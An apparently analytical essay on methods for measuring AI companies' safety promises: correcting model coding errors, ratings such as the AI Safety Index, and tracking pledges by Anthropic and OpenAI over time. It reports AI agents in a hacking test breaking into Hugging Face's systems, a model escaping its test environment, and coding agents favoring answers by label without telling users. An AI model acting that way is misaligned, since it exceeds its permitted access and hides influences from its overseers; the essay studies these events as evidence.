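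Error rates could be much higher if someone chose the model and prompt to get a particular result. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, this still happened in 69.7% of cases. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, so today's error rates are probably lower. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used newer models and still found that the choice of measurement could reverse the direction of a statistical result.

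A researcher should register the model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination tried. Human labels remain useful even in small numbers. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added model labels without correcting them. But a small sample misses many real differences.

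### Correcting a share for known errors

Two numbers describe a model's errors on a yes-or-no code. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model finds. *Specificity* is the share of other passages that the model correctly leaves out.

The observed share contains the true cases that the model found and the other passages that it flagged by mistake:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

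Solving for the true share gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a language model codes 1,000 passages from an early period and 1,000 from a late one, and 100 passages in each set contain a commitment. The model correctly flags 80 of those 100 in each set. It also wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 passages in the early set and 135 in the late set, so it counts 125 early commitments and 215 late ones. A chart of these counts would show a large increase, although the true number of passages with commitments stayed the same.

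| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Observed share | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| Corrected with each period's own specificity | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.90 | 3.6% | 16.4% |

The last row shows why researchers have to measure errors by year. Correcting both periods with the average specificity increases the false trend from 9 percentage points to almost 13.

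Specificity can fall even if the model stays the same, because the texts it codes can change. For example, companies may start to publish system cards full of sentences such as "We tested the model for cyber skills", which describe a single past act but look like commitments. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the same model, checking whether recommended items existed in a catalog, had an error rate of 2% for films on MovieLens and 22% for products on Amazon.

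The correction also needs a lot of hand coding. In the invented case, estimating specificity from 200 passages per period that contain no commitment leaves the corrected change between the periods uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. With very few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. In the catalog study, some corrected shares fell below zero where specificity was estimated from three items. The result also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

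False positives are a particular problem for rare codes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 is a true case and a model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half the cases it reports will be wrong. Someone should therefore read every passage that a model codes as a reference to extinction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another method that avoids the division. In the simplest form of this method, the researcher takes the share that people found in a random sample, adds the model's share in the whole corpus, and subtracts the model's share in that sample. If people find commitments in 9% of the sample, and the model finds them in 11.5% of the sample and 12.5% of the corpus, the estimate is 10%. The researcher also has to do this separately for each period.

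*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to report a correction for a model's coding errors. It gives the counts behind both rates (the model found 61 of 70 true cases and left out 91 of 94 others) and includes the uncertainty in those rates in its final margins of error. It also states the untested assumption that the rates hold for a type of text missing from the hand-coded sample.

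### Models that code their own makers' texts

Bias toward one company is a particular danger with model coders, because the companies under study make most of the best ones.

Finke and Casper (*Corporate Loyalty*, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favorably models discussed bad news about their own maker, on a scale from 0 (no partiality) to 1 (complete partiality). The score was 0.148 for xAI's models, 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Open discussion leaves more room for partiality than a codebook does, so the bias in coding may be smaller.

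In a test closer to coding, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026, *Value Leakage*) gave two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a file with four answers to each question and asked them to pick the best. One model had written all the answers, but the file randomly attributed them to different models. Both agents favored answers labeled with the names of more capable models and, less strongly, of models from their own company. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labeled GPT-4o in 26%, while Codex showed no preference for its own company's models. Neither agent mentioned the labels in its messages to the user.

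Asking the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Taking the names out of the file is therefore safer than asking a model to ignore them. Finke and Casper likewise found no bias when the scoring models weren't told who had made the model that wrote the answers.

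Zhu's coders were all Claude models, and the documents included Anthropic's own frameworks. Agreement among these models can't rule out a bias toward Anthropic, because they may all share it, though the overlap alone doesn't show that the codes are biased. Models from at least three makers should code the whole corpus, and no company's score should depend on its own model.

The extra models also make it possible to measure any partiality Claude has toward Anthropic. Suppose Claude finds commitments in 30% of Anthropic's passages and the other models find them in 24%, while for the remaining companies the figures are 21% and 20%. Claude's rate is then six points higher than the other models' for Anthropic but one point higher for the remaining companies, so its partiality toward Anthropic is five points.

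Using models from several makers does not catch errors that all the models share. In the manifesto test, the most common mistake by each of the eight models was to code opposition to economic growth as environmental protection. Disagreement between models is more informative, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest using it to choose which passages people should review. If some passages remain ambiguous after review, they would calculate the share of commitments twice, first counting those passages as no and then as yes. With 100 clear commitments and 60 ambiguous passages out of 1,000, the share is between 10% and 16%.

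### Reputation and masked names

A model from a neutral company may still have been trained on years of news about Anthropic's caution or xAI's scandals, which can affect how it codes the same promise from each. Two studies of older models show the effect of a name. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found that adding an Austrian party's name to a political statement changed how models labeled it. Names of moderate parties affected the models but had not affected human coders in an earlier experiment. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same financial text with and without the company's name and used the difference to measure bias.

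The same test works for safety texts. The researcher replaces every name with a neutral label such as "the Company" or "Model A", has the language model code both versions, and compares the results. A third version can swap the companies' names, so that Anthropic's promise appears under xAI's name and xAI's under Anthropic's.

Masking has to cover more than the company's name, because "Responsible Scaling Policy" identifies Anthropic just as well. Well-known passages may still be recognizable. The researcher can check by asking the model to guess the company behind each masked passage. If it is often right, masking has not ruled out the company's reputation as an influence on the coding.

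### Model updates during a study

A study that follows companies for several years may outlast the model it started with. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that model names containing "latest" can point to a new version without notice, so researchers should request an exact version. They prefer open-weight models, which a researcher can download and keep.

*OLAF* (2025), a set of guidelines for software research, recommends keeping a fixed set of hand-coded texts and rerunning the model on them whenever the version, prompt or settings change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives an example in which the model's agreement with the human codes, measured by kappa, starts at 0.61. A fall to 0.58 after a model update is acceptable, but a fall to 0.53 after a later technical change triggers a warning. Researchers should also compare how often each code appears, because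 a model can start applying a code more often while kappa stays the same.

If the original model becomes unavailable, it is best to recode the whole corpus with its replacement, because combining the old model's codes for 2024 with the new model's codes for 2026 could create a false trend like the one in the invented case. The fixed set detects only changes in the model, so researchers also need a fresh hand-coded sample each year to detect changes in how companies write.

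## Scoring companies from what they publish

Ratings combine many codes into one number or grade for each company. A grade is easy to report in a headline, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), but it doesn't show the decisions behind it. The most important decisions are what counts as evidence and how to score a company when there isn't any.

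### From eight pledges to 30 indicators

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary pledges to the White House on topics such as testing models, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated images. Apple joined them in July 2024. The White House did not specify what a company had to do to keep a pledge or set up a way to check. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House's text.

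In the seventh pledge, for example, companies promised to prioritize research on AI's risks to society, including bias and discrimination. They also committed to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues turned this pledge into four indicators.

| Indicator | Example of a yes | Example of a no | Companies with a yes |
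|---|---|---|---|
| Empowers its trust and safety team | Google: the team assesses products before launch | OpenAI: has a safety committee, but no mention of such a team | 2 of 16 |
| Advances AI safety research | Scale AI: published a test of dangerous knowledge | Adobe: only fairness research | 12 of 16 |
| Advances privacy | Apple: built a system for private AI processing | Anthropic: no evidence found | 10 of 16 |
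| Protects children | Anthropic: reports child abuse material | Nvidia: no evidence found | 11 of 16 |

To get a yes for "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

The split also left out parts of the pledge, because no indicator covers managing risks proactively or research on bias. Adobe got a no because Wang and colleagues did not count fairness research as safety research, although the pledge's title mentions bias.

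They accepted only evidence that a company had itself deliberately published by the end of 2024, which ruled out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This means that any company can raise its score by publishing more, and that a yes on an indicator relies on the company's own account of what it did. They collected each company's main documents by hand, then used a script to ask the search service Perplexity what the company had done on each indicator, and read the pages it found.

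The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple had only five months between signing and the deadline, while the others had more than 15.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap exists because membership counted as a yes on two indicators about sharing information, but removing both narrows the gap by less than four percentage points.

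### Two averages for the same pledge

The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for the pledge on protecting model weights, but its results give 22.9%. The appendix scores the 16 companies on three indicators for this pledge, and 11 of the 48 scores are yes, which matches the 22.9%.

Three of those 11 belong to Palantir, a data analytics company. Wang and colleagues gave it a yes on all three by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Without those three, 8 of 48 scores are yes, or 17%. Elsewhere, the paper counts the three as noes. It lists Palantir among 11 companies with 0% on this pledge and puts the company's overall score at 11 of 30, or 36.7%, although the appendix gives it 14.

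The correct average of the published scores is therefore 22.9%. It is still a poor summary, because Palantir got full marks for a pledge that did not apply to it. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 of 45, or about 18%.

Companies whose main models don't generate images or audio benefited in the same way from the watermarking pledge. Inflection, a chatbot startup, got four of its 11 yeses this way, and excluding those four indicators lowers its score from 37% to 27%. A scoring scheme needs a separate code for "does not apply".

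### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the search found no company document good enough to show that the company had met that part of the pledge. It doesn't mean that the company broke the pledge, because a company could have kept seven of the eight pledges in private. Only the sixth, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything.

Companies got zeros for quite different reasons. Google got one because it had published nothing on how it secured the weights of its Gemini models. Meta got one because it said it intended to detect insider threats but didn't show that it had done so. OpenAI got one even though it had published a long system card for its o1 model, because Wang and colleagues thought the card's account of the model's limitations was not comprehensive.

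Some zeros come from how Wang and colleagues split a pledge. In the fourth pledge, companies promised either to set up rewards for finding flaws in their AI systems or to add those systems to an existing reward program. Each option became a separate indicator, so Google lost a point for extending its old program instead of starting a new one, and Inflection lost a point because it had no old program to extend. If either option is enough, the average for this pledge rises from 34% to 50%.

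A company can also score zero on a topic where it has a relevant practice. Anthropic scored zero for privacy, but according to the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it was the only company in the comparison that did not train on users' conversations by default until it changed its policy in August 2025.

A yes does not prove that a company kept its pledge either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when the company also did something that worked against them. Meta, for example, got a yes for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

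Several companies published their own accounts of how they had kept the pledges, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims. Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with governments and other companies, but Wang and colleagues required something that was not already public. Salesforce cited a reward program that did not clearly cover its AI systems.

### The AI Safety Index

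The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, has expert reviewers grade companies instead of giving them yes-or-no scores. For its first index, in late 2024, seven reviewers graded six companies. Anthropic came first with a C, and Meta came last with an F. The index had 33 indicators by July 2025 and 37 by July 2026.

The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collects evidence from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey it sends to the companies. Reviewers read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them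 within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

The table gives the results from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, and the two editions that followed.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
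| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how far the reviewers differed. Their published comments show that they sometimes interpreted the evidence differently. In December 2025, for example, one thought that passing the safety benchmarks should be a minimum requirement, while another warned that the benchmarks were narrow and that companies sometimes gamed them.

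If three people grade a domain and one of them changes a D to a C, the company's overall score rises by about 0.06, which is more than several of the differences in the table. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, and Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba by 0.01. The gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta is much better evidence of a real difference.

Changes in the scores over time are harder to interpret because the panel and the indicators also changed. DeepSeek's score almost tripled between July and December 2025, and Z.ai's nearly doubled. The institute had acknowledged in July that it was judging Chinese companies by norms such as self-governance, which are less prominent in China, where the law already regulates advanced AI. For the December edition, it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and two new reviewers joined the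 panel, one of them from Beijing. Any of these changes may have raised the scores, or the companies may have improved. Both scores fell in July 2026.

### Rating frameworks and transparency

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores only companies' safety frameworks. It rates 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept. A bare mention of a topic scores 10%, a decent but incomplete treatment 50%, and an exemplary one 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

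Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, so Anthropic's score does not measure how safe it is compared with an airline.

G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which makes G42's rank a poor guide to how it compares with companies that had no such help. The result is not evidence of favoritism, since a company advised by the people who set the test would probably score well whoever marked it.

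One researcher scored three of the four parts of each framework, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores. The reviewers could see the first scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had scored the frameworks independently. Stelling and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

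The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on what they disclose, from how they built a model to how people use it. In the 2025 edition, IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, far ahead of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and xAI tied for last place at 14.

IBM scored only 53% in the pledge study. One of the criteria it failed was safety evaluations, because its technical report included no tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can be very open about how it built a model and still publish little about catastrophic risks. The AI Safety Index leaves out IBM because the index concentrates on developers of the most capable models.

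### Do the ratings agree?

The table compares the scores of companies that appear in at least two of the three safety ratings.

| Company | White House pledges | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.31 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.08 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.10 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
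| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 1.17 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the eight companies with both a pledge score and a framework score, the correlation is 0.86. Much of that agreement comes from Nvidia and Cohere, which are at the bottom of both rankings. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.66.

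For the five companies with both a framework score and an AI Safety Index score, the correlation between the two is 0.70. Five companies in random order would match at least that well 12% of the time. Using only the index's grades for safety frameworks raises the correlation to 0.90, but the institute's reviewers worked from indicators that SaferAI had developed, which accounts for some of that agreement.

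All three ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI in the first two places but disagree about the companies below them. Two put Google well ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind. They explain that Meta's framework describes specific threats and how it will monitor models after release, while Google's often uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other ratings also count research and system cards, on which Google does better. A company's rank therefore depends partly on which of its documents the raters read.

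### Safety, disclosure or resources

The survey responses are the clearest sign that the AI Safety Index partly measures disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey for the December 2025 edition (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai) took the top five places. By July 2026, Meta had started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI had stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. The four companies that did not respond, listed in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, took the bottom four places.

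If answering were unrelated to a company's rank, the chance of such an exact match would be 1 in 56 for the first edition and 1 in 126 for the second. Answering helped directly in December, when taking part was one of the indicators, and it also gives reviewers evidence on other indicators. But companies that take safety more seriously may also be more likely to answer, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

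Another of the December indicators was whether a company had endorsed a statement by the institute itself calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This measures whether the company shares the institute's politics at least as much as how it runs its tests.

Current harms is the domain that comes closest to measuring safety itself, and four of its seven indicators in December were benchmark results. The top three companies overall also did best there. Among the other five, the order was almost the reverse of the overall ranking (a correlation of −0.90). xAI was fourth overall but last on current harms, with a C for information sharing and an F for harms. DeepSeek was seventh overall and fourth on current harms. The domain also includes watermarking, which Chinese law requires, so its scores reflect more than test results. Even so, the overall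 ranking of these five companies would not have helped anyone guess which had the safer model.

Resources explain less of the difference in companies' scores. A large company can afford more people to write policies and answer surveys, and Stelling and colleagues considered only frameworks partly because counting every publication could favor large companies. But Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last in the pledge study, and Anthropic, which has far less money than Google, scored higher than Google in all three safety ratings.

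The people who make these ratings acknowledge most of their limits. In its December edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights. In the next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers marked companies down for weakening earlier pledges, and the institute concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

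Wang and colleagues defend their evidence rule on the grounds that the pledges were public and that companies say they support transparency. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework exists so that outsiders can hold a company to account. On this view, a company with careful staff and a vague framework deserves its low score, because outsiders cannot rely on what the framework leaves out. This is a good reason to rate frameworks, but not to treat the rating as a measure of how carefully a company works. A rating can also be too high, as an example from Stelling and colleagues shows. xAI's framework still earns credit for promising to share evaluation results, even though the company later released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them.

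Mistral, a French company that came last in July 2026, objected that the index penalizes open-source developers. Anyone can download its models, so its business customers can build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit. One 2025 indicator was whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard once the weights are public. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not delivered.

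Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This gives more reason to doubt the failing grades than the ranking, because a strict panel could lower every grade without changing the order of the companies.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and he took the growing number of responses as a sign that the companies care. If he is right, the ratings may improve how companies behave. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that know how they are scored can write stronger commitments mainly for their reputation, which could make the ratings less accurate.

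## Following single promises over time

A researcher can follow one promise at a time until the company keeps it, changes it or breaks it. This may take years, but it shows whether the promise holds once it becomes hard to keep. Ratings can't show that, because they only cover what a company has written by a certain date.

### The method

The work has five steps:

1. Copy the exact words, the date and the version from the document that contains the promise, not from a summary.
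2. Split the promise into the act, the condition that triggers it, the deadline and any exceptions, including those in footnotes.
3. Before looking at later events, write down what would count as keeping, revising or breaking it.
4. Look for evidence that the company does not control, such as court records or accounts by former staff. A news story that only relays the company's statement does not count.
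5. Record the company's explanation and its critics' best argument.

A company's summary of its own promise can mislead. In its blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it. A researcher who relied on the blog post would watch only for releases.

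The third step needs a fixed set of results:

| Result | Rule |
|---|---|
| Kept | The promise came due, and the company did what the wording then in force required. |
| Broken | The promise came due, and the company did not do it. |
| Revised | The company publicly changed or dropped the promise before it came due. |
| Not tested | The condition has not arisen, as far as anyone outside can see. |
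| Cannot tell | Public evidence does not settle the matter. |

A researcher studying an old promise usually knows the outcome already and may choose criteria to fit it. It helps if a colleague who has not followed what happened writes the criteria from the text of the promise alone.

The only possible result for DeepMind's ethics board is "cannot tell", because neither Google nor DeepMind published the board's terms. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended long-running talks about giving DeepMind more independence. This suggests that the founders did not get the control they wanted, but outsiders can't check whether the terms were broken without reading them.

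### A share of computing power and a deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% refers to a fixed amount, the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also did not specify whether alignment research by other teams would count toward the 20%.

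The team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received its share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure for computing power.

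OpenAI broke the pledge if it was a promise to that team, but if it was about the company's total spending on the problem, OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet it. Only the company's internal records could show whether it is on course.

The frameworks promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are much easier to follow, because anyone can check whether a document exists. The companies agreed to publish them by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Several companies published theirs in the days before the deadline. Stelling and colleagues found that six had still not published one by late 2025.

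xAI met the deadline with only a draft, in which it promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that xAI had missed that date, and the company published its framework in August. Without the three-month deadline, nobody could have called it late.

### Limits on military use

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google published its AI principles. It promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The promise had no end date, but Google wrote that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

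Google removed the passage in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that a global competition for leadership in AI was under way and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch answered that voluntary principles were no substitute for binding law.

Critics had already accused Google of ignoring its principles by selling cloud computing to the Israeli government under a 2021 contract, Project Nimbus. But harming people is not the principal purpose of a general cloud service, so the contract alone does not break the promise as Google wrote it. The promise is recorded as "revised". DeepMind's 2018 pledge not to work on lethal autonomous weapons needs a separate entry, because Google's edit did not cancel it.

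Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in response the president ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. Taylor Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful on 28 August 2026, while a second case was still pending. Researchers should confirm this in the court records, since the article contains errors on another subject.

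This is good evidence of conduct because much of it came from the government, which had no reason to flatter Anthropic. It fits the method less well because there is no single dated promise to follow. The limits were conditions of use, which a company can change from one contract to the next.

### Clauses about rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, and to help it instead. In 2025, however, it reserved the right to lower its own requirements in response to a careless rival.

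Only OpenAI can decide whether a rival's chances meet the Charter's condition, and it has never announced that they have. OpenAI left the clause out of its new principles in April 2026, but this did not clearly cancel it in the Charter. The promise is best recorded as "not tested", with a note that it may have lapsed.

OpenAI justified the 2025 clause by arguing that a reckless rival could raise the risk for everyone and so reduce the benefit of OpenAI's own safeguards. Before lowering them, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

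Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025). They had reason to worry, since a clause like this lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. But the conditions are fairly strict, and OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its August and September 2026 posts about Astra, its most dangerous model at the time. So this promise is also untested. OpenAI would break it by lowering its requirements without meeting every condition, and outsiders would find an unannounced change hard to detect.

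### Anthropic's safeguards and its commitment to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards when a model reached a dangerous level of ability. If it couldn't do that in time, it promised to pause development and deployment.

Claude Opus 4 triggered the promise about safeguards, and Anthropic applied the stricter ones on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what they had to achieve, a revision its log describes as a minor change to a footnote (Anthropic, 2026). Under the old security standard, the only insiders the safeguards did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new standard exempted all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic therefore kept the promise as revised, but may not have met the earlier standard.

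Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The measures it would need for more powerful models became recommendations for the whole industry, and the company committed itself only to a more modest list. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act.
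- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A company acting alone might find the strictest measures impossible. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", as Firstpost reported.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

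Williams and Freund give the best account of both sides in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. They point out that a footnote had always contained an exception to the commitment. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Readers nonetheless took the commitment to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

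Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which it thought would let less careful companies take the lead. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, but this would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last choice, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they also think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a commitment still in force would have caused a scandal.

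Anthropic had made a similar promise at Seoul, where the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic did not mention that pledge in its post about version 3.0, so a researcher should keep following it separately.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its policy does not seem to have required this. Anthropic had added a line in April clarifying that it remained free to pause, and on 2 December it still listed the July version of the policy as current (Anthropic, 2026).

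The pause can't count as keeping the old promise, because that promise was no longer in force and had also covered training. But it is evidence against the critics Mowshowitz describes, who expected Anthropic to do nothing that would much interfere with its business. They could reply that Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

### Did OpenAI's framework stop a training run?

Several outlets reported in August and September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed or paused work over safety concerns, but they disagreed about the specific reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause in training to a model that had escaped its test environment. Voss wrote that OpenAI stopped its largest run because researchers had rated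 Astra "Critical", the framework's highest danger level.

OpenAI's own posts give this order of events:

- **July:** OpenAI's agents, running a test of hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its research work immediately.
- **7 August:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only those activities involving Astra that did not meet new security controls.
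- **18 August:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical, and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

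OpenAI did hold back a large run, but the framework was only part of the reason. In its 18 August post, the company cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September it linked the two-week pause to the break-in, which did not involve Astra. Voss's version can't be right, because OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical until four days after the run restarted.

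Voss also wrote that business customers lost access in the middle of tasks. OpenAI's posts do not mention this, and Astra was not yet on sale. OpenAI did warn in the posts that, after release, a safety monitor might stop customers' tasks, which may be where the story came from.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI interrupted the run or only delayed it. In August the company called the run "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but in September the company wrote that it had "restarted" the run.

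In the framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework does not make clear whether this promise applied only once OpenAI had rated the model Critical, or as soon as it could not rule out the danger. Under the first reading, OpenAI kept the promise, because it says the safeguards were in place by then. Under the second, it did not fully keep the promise, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI did meet the framework's requirement to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

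OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it still described that update as future work, and in September *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. This was an expectation, not a promise, but it matters because the update was the obvious place to specify the safeguards a Critical model needs.

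OpenAI wrote that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It then released Astra, which OpenAI (2026) called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Later in September, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

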